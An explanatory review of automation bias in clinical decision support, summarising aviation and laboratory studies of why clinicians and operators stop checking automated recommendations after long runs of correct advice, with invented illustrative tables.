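# Automation bias in clinical decision support: why clinicians may stop checking AI recommendations that have been right for a long time

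## Clinical decision support and the meaning of automation bias

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice, such as a warning about a prescription, a mark on an image, a risk score or a proposed diagnosis. The clinician still makes the decision. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (2026), a review of diagnostic errors, describes the software's purpose as aiding clinicians, not replacing them. The doctor, nurse or pharmacist reading the advice therefore has to notice when it is wrong.

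Automation bias is one of the main reasons to doubt that clinicians will always check an AI's recommendations. It means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, so that the user repeats the machine's errors. The problem is harder to notice when the software is good, because users of a system that has been right for months have had few errors to catch, and the one patient for whom it is wrong may look much like the others on the screen. Psychologists first measured the effect in flight simulators in the 1990s, and medicine has adopted much of their vocabulary.

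### Kinds of advice, and when it arrives

Prescribing alerts are the simplest kind of decision support. When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it against fixed rules and shows a warning if, for example, two drugs interact or a dose is above a limit. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a shift from these rules towards models that adjust warnings to the patient's kidney function, allergies and other drugs, and to the warnings that prescribers have previously dismissed.

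Image-analysis software takes in a radiograph, a retinal photograph or a tissue slide and produces a label, an outline around a suspicious area or a probability map. This description comes from *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* (2026), whose classification of systems applies equally to human patients. Risk scores instead use vital signs, laboratory results and sometimes free-text notes from the health record. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* (2025) describes early-warning models for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), acute kidney injury and general deterioration, many of which alert staff hours before the traditional criteria would.

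The newest kind is advice from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to *A roadmap for medical large language models* (2026), researchers have explored using them to summarise years of a patient's records, interpret clinical narratives and propose a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. Such advice is harder to check than an alert, because an alert makes one claim while a page of fluent text may make thirty, only one of them wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, warns that fabricated statements in such text are easy to overlook, and anticipates errors such as starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection.

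Some of these systems also give advice by not flagging anything. If software screens every scan for tumours, an unmarked scan implies that the software found none, even if nobody intended it to. Similarly, an order that triggers no alert implies that the system found no problem with it.

Advice can arrive before, during or after the clinician's own judgement. A sepsis score often comes before it, since a nurse may see the number before seeing the patient. A prescribing alert comes after the doctor has chosen a drug but before the order takes effect. A conversation with a language model runs alongside the doctor's thinking, and each answer shapes the next question. A hospital may display image marks as soon as the radiologist opens the scan, or hold them back until she has recorded her own reading. The veterinary paper's diagram of good practice places the software's output after the case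 presentation, data collection and initial assessment, but a busy clinician can easily open the output first. Automation bias is easier to detect when the advice comes second, because the clinician's initial answer can be compared with the final one. If the advice comes first, nobody, including the clinician, can say with confidence what the clinician would have concluded alone.

### The four outcomes

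*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department evaluating a patient with chest pain. She takes the history, examines the patient, orders an electrocardiogram and blood tests, and then consults a newly acquired AI system for diagnosis and treatment advice. To extend the example, suppose the system suggests a heart attack and recommends blood-thinning drugs. That is right for most patients with these findings, but a few have a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, and blood thinners can be dangerous for them. One clue to a tear is a marked difference in blood pressure between the two arms, and both readings are in the patient's notes.

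The advice is either right or wrong, and the doctor either follows it or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** (heart attack) | The patient gets the correct treatment | Under-reliance: the correct treatment comes late or never |
| **Advice wrong** (torn aorta) | Over-reliance: the patient gets a dangerous drug | The doctor has caught the error |

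Over-reliance is accepting a recommendation one should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a recommendation one should have accepted. A doctor who catches a wrong recommendation may still reach a wrong answer, for example by rejecting a diagnosis of heart attack and settling on a pulled muscle when the patient has neither. Researchers therefore have to measure separately whether people followed the advice and whether their final answer was correct.

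Over-reliance takes two forms. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the doctor gives blood thinners to the patient with the torn aorta because the system recommended them. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if the system also screens for aortic tears and shows no warning for this patient, a doctor who would otherwise have compared the blood pressure readings from both arms might assume there is no tear and not look at them. Looking up those readings would have been checking, which here means consulting the evidence needed to judge a recommendation before accepting it.

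Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is for the case at hand. This is a demanding standard because reliability can vary between kinds of patient. A system may be right for 96% of chest-pain patients but for far fewer of those whose pain began suddenly between the shoulder blades. A doctor who knows the first figure can still trust the system too much with the second kind of patient. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) gives a technical reason to expect such differences: a normally reliable model may still make confident but wrong predictions when an input is unlike the examples it learned from. Trust can also be too low. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even where it demonstrably outperforms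 human judgement.

### Origins in the cockpit

The idea of automation bias grew out of a practical question about checklists. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) put crews through a simulated flight with an engine shutdown. Some used a traditional paper checklist and others used one of two electronic versions. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots with an electronic checklist followed its faulty recommendation and shut down the engine that was not on fire, compared with 25% of those with paper. Mosier, Palmer and Degani suggested that an electronic checklist can encourage crews to rely on it for the state of the aircraft instead of reading the aircraft's instruments, and so discourage them from gathering information. Because a quarter of the pilots with paper also shut down the wrong engine, the electronic checklist can account for at most the difference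 between the groups.

Six years later, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave the definition that most later work starts from. They defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors that people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental short cut. Under this definition the bias is the errors themselves, but other writers use the term for the habit that leads to them. A clinician who never checks recommendations but has so far been lucky would show automation bias only in the second sense, because she has not yet made an error.

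Their participants were airline-type pilots used to "glass" cockpits, which show flight information on electronic displays. In one event, a false warning signalled an engine fire. Every pilot who faced it shut the engine down, though Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that "virtually all" did. Ignorance does not explain this, because the pilots had been reminded of five other indicators of a real fire, according to Aviation Today. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would respond to such a warning by reducing the engine's power to idle, not by shutting it down.

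When pilots in the study described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never been there. A clinician who sincerely reports having checked may likewise be wrong, so interviews and questionnaires are weak evidence about checking. More experienced pilots were also more prone to omission errors. Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues found that pattern in an analysis after the fact, and careful people may simply be the ones who feel accountable.

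The false fire warning can occur only where there is a warning system, so it cannot show how pilots without one would have done. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made that comparison in their 1999 paper, "Does automation bias decision-making?" Skitka describes what is evidently the same experiment in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target aligned with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Across the eight flights, they had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid missed six events, gave a wrong instruction on six others and was right on the remaining 88. The experimenters told the students with the aid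 that it was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate. These students could check the aid by glancing at another part of the same screen.

On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six silent events (about 41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same events (about 3%). Skitka counted any response as noticing the event, even a wrong one, which may understate both miss rates but leaves the comparison fair. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. Yet over all 100 events they did better than the unaided students, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid helped so much on the 88 events where it was right. Following the aid every time would have given 88 correct responses, so the aided students scored almost the same as the aid alone, even though they also had perfectly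 reliable instruments.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they guessed that it gave notice of 81% of the events it should have, when the true figure was 94%. So people can underrate a system and still make errors by following it, and a survey of clinicians' trust in their software is a poor guide to how they will act on it. The students who made more errors of either kind were also more inclined to agree that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the task.

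These participants were students doing a simple task. Clinicians have knowledge that the students lacked, but checking a recommendation usually takes them far more than a glance. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* later applied the same comparison with a control group to medicine. Compared with prescribing without alerts, correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect decision support increased them by 86.6%.

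### Complacency, anchoring, alert fatigue and justified trust

Several other things can lead a clinician to the same wrong answer or look like automation bias to an observer. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests that too much reliance is the only cause, when several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. This can lead people to prescribe more training or new procedures as a standard remedy. For example, a radiologist may miss an unmarked tumour because a false mark elsewhere on the scan drew her eye, not because she took the missing mark as reassurance. It is safest to use "over-reliance" to describe what people did, without implying why they did it.

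Automation complacency is the concept closest to automation bias. It means monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, and so missing its failures. It is usually explained by where people direct their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the conditions in which people using imperfect decision support are least likely to catch its errors: the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. A person can be complacent for months without causing harm if the system does not fail in that time. Automation bias can also occur in someone who is monitoring closely. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which people follow the system without consulting evidence that contradicts it, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway.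 The doctor who reads both arm pressures, sees that they differ and still gives the blood thinners shows the strong form, even though she is paying attention. A radiologist who gives each unmarked scan four seconds and misses a tumour is harder to classify, because she has monitored too little and has also relied on the absence of a mark instead of searching the scan herself. Jovchevski and colleagues think that complacency and the weak form share many features. In a case like hers, there may be no fact that settles which label is correct.

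Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one hears, whatever its source. A senior colleague who says at handover that a patient is having a heart attack can mislead a junior doctor as much as software can. The fact that advice comes from a machine makes a difference only if people follow it further than they would follow the same wrong advice from a person at the same moment. Testing this requires an experiment with both kinds of adviser, not just a comparison of aided and unaided clinicians. Errors involving language models can be hard to classify. If a patient has a torn aorta and a model lists it fourth of five possible diagnoses, the doctor may consider only the first. Her mistake might be deference to the machine's ranking, or she might have treated a textbook list the same way.

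Alert fatigue causes the opposite problem, under-reliance. Prescribers see so many pointless warnings that they stop reading them, and then dismiss one that matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that most alerts are clinically irrelevant to the patient concerned, though it cautions that the findings come largely from single sites or national health services and may not carry over to poorer countries. A clinician can have both problems with the same software, and quite possibly with the same patient. For example, a doctor can click away every alert that appears and, on the same afternoon, over-rely on the system by treating the absence of an alert as proof that a prescription is safe. A single score for her trust in the system would miss both problems.

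A clinician who follows a system with an excellent record, when no available evidence contradicts it, has not reasoned badly even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues count following a machine's output as automation bias only if there was accessible evidence against it. They also leave room to exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. However, it is not always clear which evidence counts as accessible. Two blood-pressure readings in the notes clearly do, but a CT scan that would show the tear is harder to classify if it means an hour's wait and a dose of radiation. Whether the doctor was biased in not ordering the scan depends on what a reasonable doctor would have done, which can't be determined from the error alone.

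A clinician may also follow wrong advice when she would have made the same mistake alone. The junior doctor may have settled on a heart attack before she opened the software, so that its agreement changed nothing. In the table of outcomes, this is over-reliance because she accepted a recommendation she should have rejected, yet the software did not cause the error and at most failed to prevent it. Or she may have accepted the recommendation without forming a view, but would have reached the same wrong diagnosis if she had tried. In that case, she showed automation bias in how she decided, but it had no effect on the patient. An observer cannot reliably tell either doctor from one whose error the software caused, but researchers can compare groups.

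### Measuring the bias

Researchers usually have clinicians judge the same set of cases with and without the software, using cases whose right answers are already known. They then divide the cases by whether the software's advice was right or wrong. The unaided clinicians never saw that advice, but their results go into the same two columns because they show how hard each group of cases was. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

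| Correct final decisions (invented figures) | Advice right (960 cases) | Advice wrong (40 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 768 (80%) | 32 (80%) | 800 |
| With the software | 864 (90%) | 20 (50%) | 884 |
| Difference | +96 | −12 | +84 |

The evidence of automation bias is in the middle column. Unaided clinicians get 8 of those 40 cases wrong, and aided clinicians get 20 wrong. The software therefore added a net 12 or so errors, though no one can identify the particular patients affected. For example, it might have misled clinicians on 14 cases and prevented errors on 2 others by giving advice odd enough to prompt a second look.

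In the first column the software prevents 96 errors, more than the 12 that automation bias causes, so total accuracy rises from 800 to 884. The bias still has a large effect on the cases it touches. The same clinicians show automation bias and benefit overall from the software, as Skitka's students did. Both the 12 added errors and the net gain of 84 are therefore correct descriptions of this table.

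Some errors may matter more than others. If the 12 new errors were on average more than eight times as harmful as the 96 that the software prevented, patients would be worse off despite the higher score. The first column also shows a problem unrelated to automation bias. Aided clinicians still got 96 cases wrong when the advice was right, so in this example under-reliance causes more errors than over-reliance does.

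The overall result also depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong. With the software, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points where the advice is right and falls by 30 where it is wrong, so the gain disappears once a quarter of the advice is wrong. Researchers studying wrong advice have a reason to include plenty of it, because 40 cases in 1,000 give them little to analyse. If they make half the advice wrong and clinicians behave exactly as before, unaided clinicians still get 800 cases right, while aided clinicians get 700, made up of 450 of the 500 with right advice and 250 of the 500 with wrong advice. The software now appears to do harm, although neither it nor the clinicians have changed. Such an experiment can give a good estimate of the 30-point fall, but its total is very little help in judging whether the software would benefit patients in an ordinary clinic, where the advice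 is wrong far less often.

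## Why a run of correct recommendations reduces checking

According to the standard account in psychology, each correct recommendation raises a clinician's trust in the software. As her trust rises, she puts less effort into checking and gives her attention to other work. She then notices fewer of the software's errors, so its record looks better to her than it is, which raises her trust further.

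Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe the decline in checking as a self-amplifying loop. If checking less has no bad consequences, the user learns to keep doing it, and the more reliable the system is, the longer she can go without a bad consequence. They also describe an opposing loop, in which a system failure makes the user trust the system less and check more. But this loop can only start if she notices the failure. If a radiologist accepts a scan on which the software missed a tumour, and nobody finds the tumour for two years, the error does not lower her trust in the software during that time.

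Some of these steps have much better evidence than others. The last one, in which less checking improves the apparent record, follows mostly from arithmetic, because fewer checks catch fewer errors.

### How less checking improves the apparent record

Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases, or 20 in 1,000, and clinicians catch half of the errors in the recommendations they check. The table gives invented results for three clinicians who use this system and choose at random which cases to check.

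| Cases checked | Errors noticed | Errors accepted | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1% |
| 500 | 5 | 15 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 2 | 18 | 0.2% |

The system seems five times as reliable to the third clinician as to the first, although both use the same software. The third clinician has also accepted 18 wrong recommendations, compared with the first clinician's 10. If she takes the 0.2% figure as a reason to check only one case in twenty, she will notice about one error in every 2,000 cases.

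She mistakenly divides the 2 errors she noticed by all 1,000 cases, although she checked only 200 of them. Dividing by 200 gives 1%, the same figure as the first clinician's, and doubling that to allow for the errors that checks miss gives the true rate of 2%. But a busy clinician is unlikely to count her checks, and an unchecked case that causes no trouble feels much like a success.

The table assumes that she picks cases at random. If she checks the one-fifth of cases where the advice seems odd, she may catch nearly as many errors as someone who checks everything, and the errors she misses will be those that look ordinary. Errors can also be discovered without any check, for example when a pathologist reports on a biopsy. But the report may come months later and go to a different doctor.

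### What a clean run proves

A long run of correct advice is evidence that a system is reliable. Suppose a clinician has seen 100 recommendations and all of them were correct. If she initially considered every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior), she should now expect an error rate of 1/(100 + 2), or about 1%.

She can also work out an upper bound on the error rate. A system that was wrong 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 cases without an error, so the 95% upper confidence bound after 100 correct outputs is about 3%. For longer runs, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of correct outputs, so she would need about 300 to bring it down to 1%.

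Both calculations assume that every case carries the same risk of an error and that cases are independent, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. Both assumptions can be false for clinical software. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from those the model was trained on, errors may cluster, and 100 correct outputs on images from the old scanner are weak evidence about how the model will perform with the new one. A software update can have the same effect.

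A long run of correct recommendations may also hide a high error rate in one kind of patient. Suppose a system is wrong for 30% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of cases, and is never wrong for anyone else. Its overall error rate is 1.5%, so a clinician who sees 100 independent cases has about a 22% chance (0.985¹⁰⁰) of seeing no errors.

Those 100 cases would include only about five patients from the group. After five correct outputs, the same calculations give an expected error rate of one in seven and an upper bound of about 45%. So the clinician has learned almost nothing about the system's reliability for the patients it is most likely to fail, despite learning a good deal about its overall reliability.

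Clinicians also know only that they noticed no errors in a run, not that there were none. The system in the table, which is wrong in 2% of cases, has about a 13% chance of being right 100 times in a row. But a clinician who checks every case and catches half the errors has a 37% chance of noticing none in 100 cases. If she checks only a fifth of the cases and catches half the errors in those, the chance is 82%. Noticing no errors is then very weak evidence that the system is accurate, because she would probably have noticed none anyway.

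### Where the attention goes

The evidence that people shift their attention away from reliable automation comes mainly from aviation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people without pilot training do several simulated flight tasks at once. Participants controlled the aircraft's path and fuel by hand while automation dealt with engine malfunctions, and they had to step in when the automation missed one. The automation caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some participants, while its reliability alternated between high and low for others.

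Participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. When watching the engine gauges was their only task, they detected nearly all of the failures. They were therefore able to spot the failures, but missed most of them when the automation's reliability was constant and other tasks also needed their attention.

Even in this experiment's constant condition, the automation missed malfunctions in every session, so the result concerns steady reliability, not an error-free run. Hospital software probably resembles the constant condition more than the variable one, since its reliability seldom changes every few minutes. Clinicians also rarely have monitoring as their only job.

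*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) raises the possibility that complacency does not require much conscious trust. It presents a computational model, based on simple learning networks, that reproduces the basic complacency effect, the difference between constant and variable reliability, and the benefit of handing control back to the operator from time to time. The model does this without any conscious judgment about whether the machine deserves trust. This does not prove that people become complacent in the same way, but it is a reason not to assume that a clinician who has stopped checking decided to.

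Eye-tracking gives a more direct measure of attention. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave air traffic controllers an aid that warned them when two aircraft were on course to pass too close. When the aid failed to warn them, controllers were worse at detecting the conflict than when they worked without it. Those who missed the conflict had also looked at the radar display less. This fits the account well, but because the controllers chose where to look, tiredness or lower ability might explain both the reduced looking and the missed conflicts.

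In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research and proposed a model that integrates automation complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately. They argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. In each case, the user gives too little attention to the information that would reveal the error. How strongly this happens depends on the person, the situation and the system, which influence one another over time.

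Their review found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it, so there is little reason to expect seniority alone to protect a consultant. The model allows for personal, situational and technical causes, so it would be hard to find a result that contradicted it. This makes it more useful for organising such findings than for predicting new ones.

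Alberdi et al. argue that many apparent cases of complacency may come from the difficulty of deciding under uncertainty. For example, a radiologist might look hard at a faint shadow, fail to make up her mind, and then decide it is harmless because the software did not mark it. If the shadow is a tumour, her error looks like inattention in the hospital's records, but telling her to pay more attention would not have helped.

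### The first failure

If people pay less attention to a system that has always been right, they should be especially bad at catching the first error they meet. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, attribute some over-reliance to the long period of proper functioning before a highly reliable system's first failure.

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin studied first failures of automated aids with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Engineering students learned to diagnose faults, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor, from tank levels and gas flows. They then worked with an automated aid that raised an alarm and named the fault, while also doing two other small tasks. To check the aid's diagnosis, they had to click on each reading, which then stayed visible for ten seconds. The experimenters told them that the aid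 could fail and that they should check it.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 students, 23 of whom were included in the analysis. During training, about half the students met two faults for which the diagnostic aid raised no alarm, while the aid worked perfectly for the others. In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then raised no alarm for the tenth. Among the students who had never seen the aid fail, 80% missed that fault, but only 22% missed the fault when the aid failed in the same way three faults later. Among the students who had already seen it fail in training, 18% missed the fault each time.

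The first group's large improvement after a single failure strongly supports a first-failure effect, though each group had only about a dozen people.

The students did not apply what they had learned about the alarms to the diagnoses. For the fourteenth and last fault, the aid raised the alarm correctly but named the wrong fault. It had already failed to raise two alarms in the main session alone, yet 74% of the students followed its wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues infer that people judge a system's functions separately. A radiologist who has seen her software miss a fracture might therefore search unmarked scans more carefully but still accept its marks as readily as before.

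The students' earlier checking predicted who would follow the wrong diagnosis. Over the first nine faults, those who later followed it opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught the error. But their checking did not decline measurably over those nine faults. Some students checked little from the start, so the aid's run of correct diagnoses did not necessarily make them careless.

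People might also have accepted a wrong diagnosis because the fault was hard to diagnose. To test this, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared 42 students who used one of three versions of the aid with 14 who worked alone. After 18 correct diagnoses in the main session, the aid gave a wrong one, and 43% of the aided students followed it. Of the 14 working alone, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the advice, rather than the difficulty of the fault, must have caused most of the aided students' errors. As in the experiments with Skitka's students, the aid helped when it was right. Aided students diagnosed close to 100% of the other faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those working alone.

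Manzey and colleagues also found that, over two hours with the aid, students gradually opened fewer of the readings that were useful for judging a diagnosis but kept opening about 93% of the strictly necessary ones. This looks more like learning an efficient routine than becoming careless, though it leaves open whether the routine is reasonable. The students also checked less thoroughly when checking was harder. They completed 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, which took two readings to confirm, and 91% for the most complex, which also required them to adjust the system and see how it responded.

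### Whether a longer run does more harm

Most of these experiments cannot show that a longer run of correct advice makes people worse at catching errors, because they did not vary the length of the run. Bahner and colleagues gave all their students the same sequence of faults in the main session, and in the experiment with 56 students, everyone with the aid saw the same number of correct diagnoses before the wrong one. Metzger and Parasuraman compared controllers with and without working automation, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied how steady the automation was. These studies measure what people do after a period of good advice, but not whether 1,000 correct recommendations would be more dangerous than 20.

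Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to testing this in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. They placed a single failure either early or late in a session, and fewer participants detected the late one. But a late failure comes after more minutes of watching as well as more correct outputs. People get worse at watching for rare events as time passes, even without automation, so fatigue or boredom could explain the result.

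In a second experiment, first reported by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey in 2010, Manzey and colleagues varied the number of correct diagnoses directly. They divided 88 students into four groups of 22. Two groups saw 5 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and the other two saw 20. In each pair, one group had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
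|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Among students who had never seen the aid fail, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Students with the longer run had also had more practice at the task, which might have offset any harm from growing trust. Seeing the aid fail earlier made a much clearer difference. Of the 44 students who had seen it fail, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

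Trust changed roughly as the feedback loop predicts. Among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses before the aid first failed, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks and fell sharply after the failure. When the aid failed early, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Reichenbach and colleagues note that this agrees with Lee and Moray (1992), who also tracked how trust changes as people supervise an automated process.

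Checking did not fall significantly from block to block in either group, even while trust was rising. Students who had experienced the early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for those who had not, and they kept this up for the whole session although their trust was recovering. The early failure therefore had a more lasting effect on how much students checked than on how much they said they trusted the aid.

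The experiment therefore supports the first step of the loop, that success builds trust, but not the second, that trust reduces checking. It is only weak evidence against the second step. The experimenters had just trained these students and told them to check, and nearly all still did, which left little room to see a gradual decline. Twenty correct recommendations is also far fewer than a clinician might see in a month. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months and years in the real world, while a laboratory has to reproduce them in a few hours. A better test would record what clinicians open from their first week with a system, and run long enough to show whether they check less over time.

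### Looking without seeing

Many of the students who followed wrong diagnoses had looked at the evidence. In the experiment with 56 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to tell that it was wrong. About a fifth of Bahner's students who followed the wrong diagnosis had done the same.

While the aid was right, the students who would later catch its error spent about as long on each reading as those who would miss it. When the readings contradicted the aid, the students who caught the error slowed down, while the others kept their usual pace, as if they hadn't noticed the contradiction.

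In the experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues looked for the reason by stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis and asking what they had seen. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings were. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one of the 11 knew about all the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall everything they had checked.

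Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The students may instead have registered the readings and then misremembered them to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. Mosier's pilots similarly "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared. But if the students had registered the contradiction, they would probably have slowed down, and the first experiment found no slowing. With so few students in each category, both explanations remain possible.

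Hospitals can't confirm from electronic records alone that clinicians are checking recommendations. A record can show that the junior doctor opened both blood-pressure readings before she accepted a diagnosis of heart attack, but not that she noticed they were different. If most recommendations are right, she may have made the same check dozens of times and found that the readings matched, and by then she may be opening them out of habit without comparing them.

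### Rare errors are harder to spot

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even when they have no machine to rely on. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wrong recommendations become rarer as software improves, so a clinician may become more likely to miss each one that remains.

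Later researchers disagreed about the cause. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back an answer they had just given, and the extra misses largely disappeared. This suggested people who almost always answer "no" get into a rhythm and press the key too soon. If so, the effect might be unimportant in medicine, where a radiologist can usually correct a report.

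In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known results into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these mammograms, compared with 12% when the same mammograms were read in a set where half the cases had cancer. Hasty key presses alone cannot explain this difference, at least for this task.

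The rare-target effect complicates the evidence on automation, because it predicts that people will miss a larger share of a reliable system's errors even if their trust never changes. A more reliable system can still be safer for patients, so the effect alone is not a reason for hospitals to choose worse software. Suppose, with invented figures, that one system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and clinicians miss 30% of them, while a better one makes 10 errors and clinicians miss 60%. Clinicians would miss 15 errors with the first system and 6 with the second.

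### When outcomes contradict the software

Clinicians who stop checking recommendations might still correct their trust by seeing how their patients do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from outcomes this way. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform and analysed results from 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the treatment and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

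The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the treatment and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians still treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

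In the second experiment, the treatment had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was 0 for both groups. They mistakenly believed the labels and thought the treatment worked, even though they had seen the outcome of each decision they made.

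The physicians' own choices may explain part of this. With those treatment rates, a typical physician in the second experiment would treat about 23 "highly sensitive" patients and see 16 recover, but would treat only 11 "low sensitivity" patients and see about 8 recover. A physician who remembers the recoveries but forgets how many patients she treated will think the label was right. To find out that the treatment was useless, she would have to compare treated with untreated patients, but she would have left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Physicians who treated more "low sensitivity" patients also tended to rate the treatment as more effective for those patients. This fits the explanation, although Vinas and colleagues caution that their design cannot prove it.

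The physicians had the same problem as a clinician who seldom checks. Because they acted on the advice, they collected less of the evidence that could have shown it was wrong, and the evidence they did collect seemed to support it.

A physician who initially believed the labels could reasonably have kept some of that belief after 60 patients, because small samples are noisy. The researchers did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and they think the participants probably assumed that someone had. That assumption might justify part of the gap between the two groups of patients. A rating of 67.6 for a treatment with no effect is harder to justify, but the AI may not have caused it. People often overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, and no group of physicians saw the patients without AI labels, so the experiments cannot show how much of the overrating the AI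 caused. They also do not test a run of correct advice, because the labels were uninformative throughout.

Physicians in practice know much more about their patients than a label, and some of that knowledge might make them suspicious sooner. But the physicians in the study learned every patient's outcome within seconds, whereas a doctor who sends someone home from the emergency department on the software's advice may never hear what happened next.

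## When checking less is reasonable

A clinician who checks a system less as its record of correct recommendations grows may be using her time well. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, made a similar argument in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). They accepted that operators miss some failures of reliable systems, but objected to calling the operators complacent on that evidence alone.

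### Moray and Inagaki's argument

Their argument starts from the fact that attention is limited. A nurse who is looking at one patient's monitor can't also be looking at another's, so she should look most often where she is most likely to find a problem. A reliable system rarely has a problem, so she should check it rarely. Some failures will then come and go between checks, and even a nurse who divides her attention perfectly will miss them.

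Suppose a clinician's best plan, given her other patients, is to look at one patient's monitor every ten minutes. If that patient's blood pressure falls dangerously low for four minutes and the automatic alarm fails to sound, she has a 40% chance of looking in time. She would miss 60% of such episodes even though she was following the best plan.

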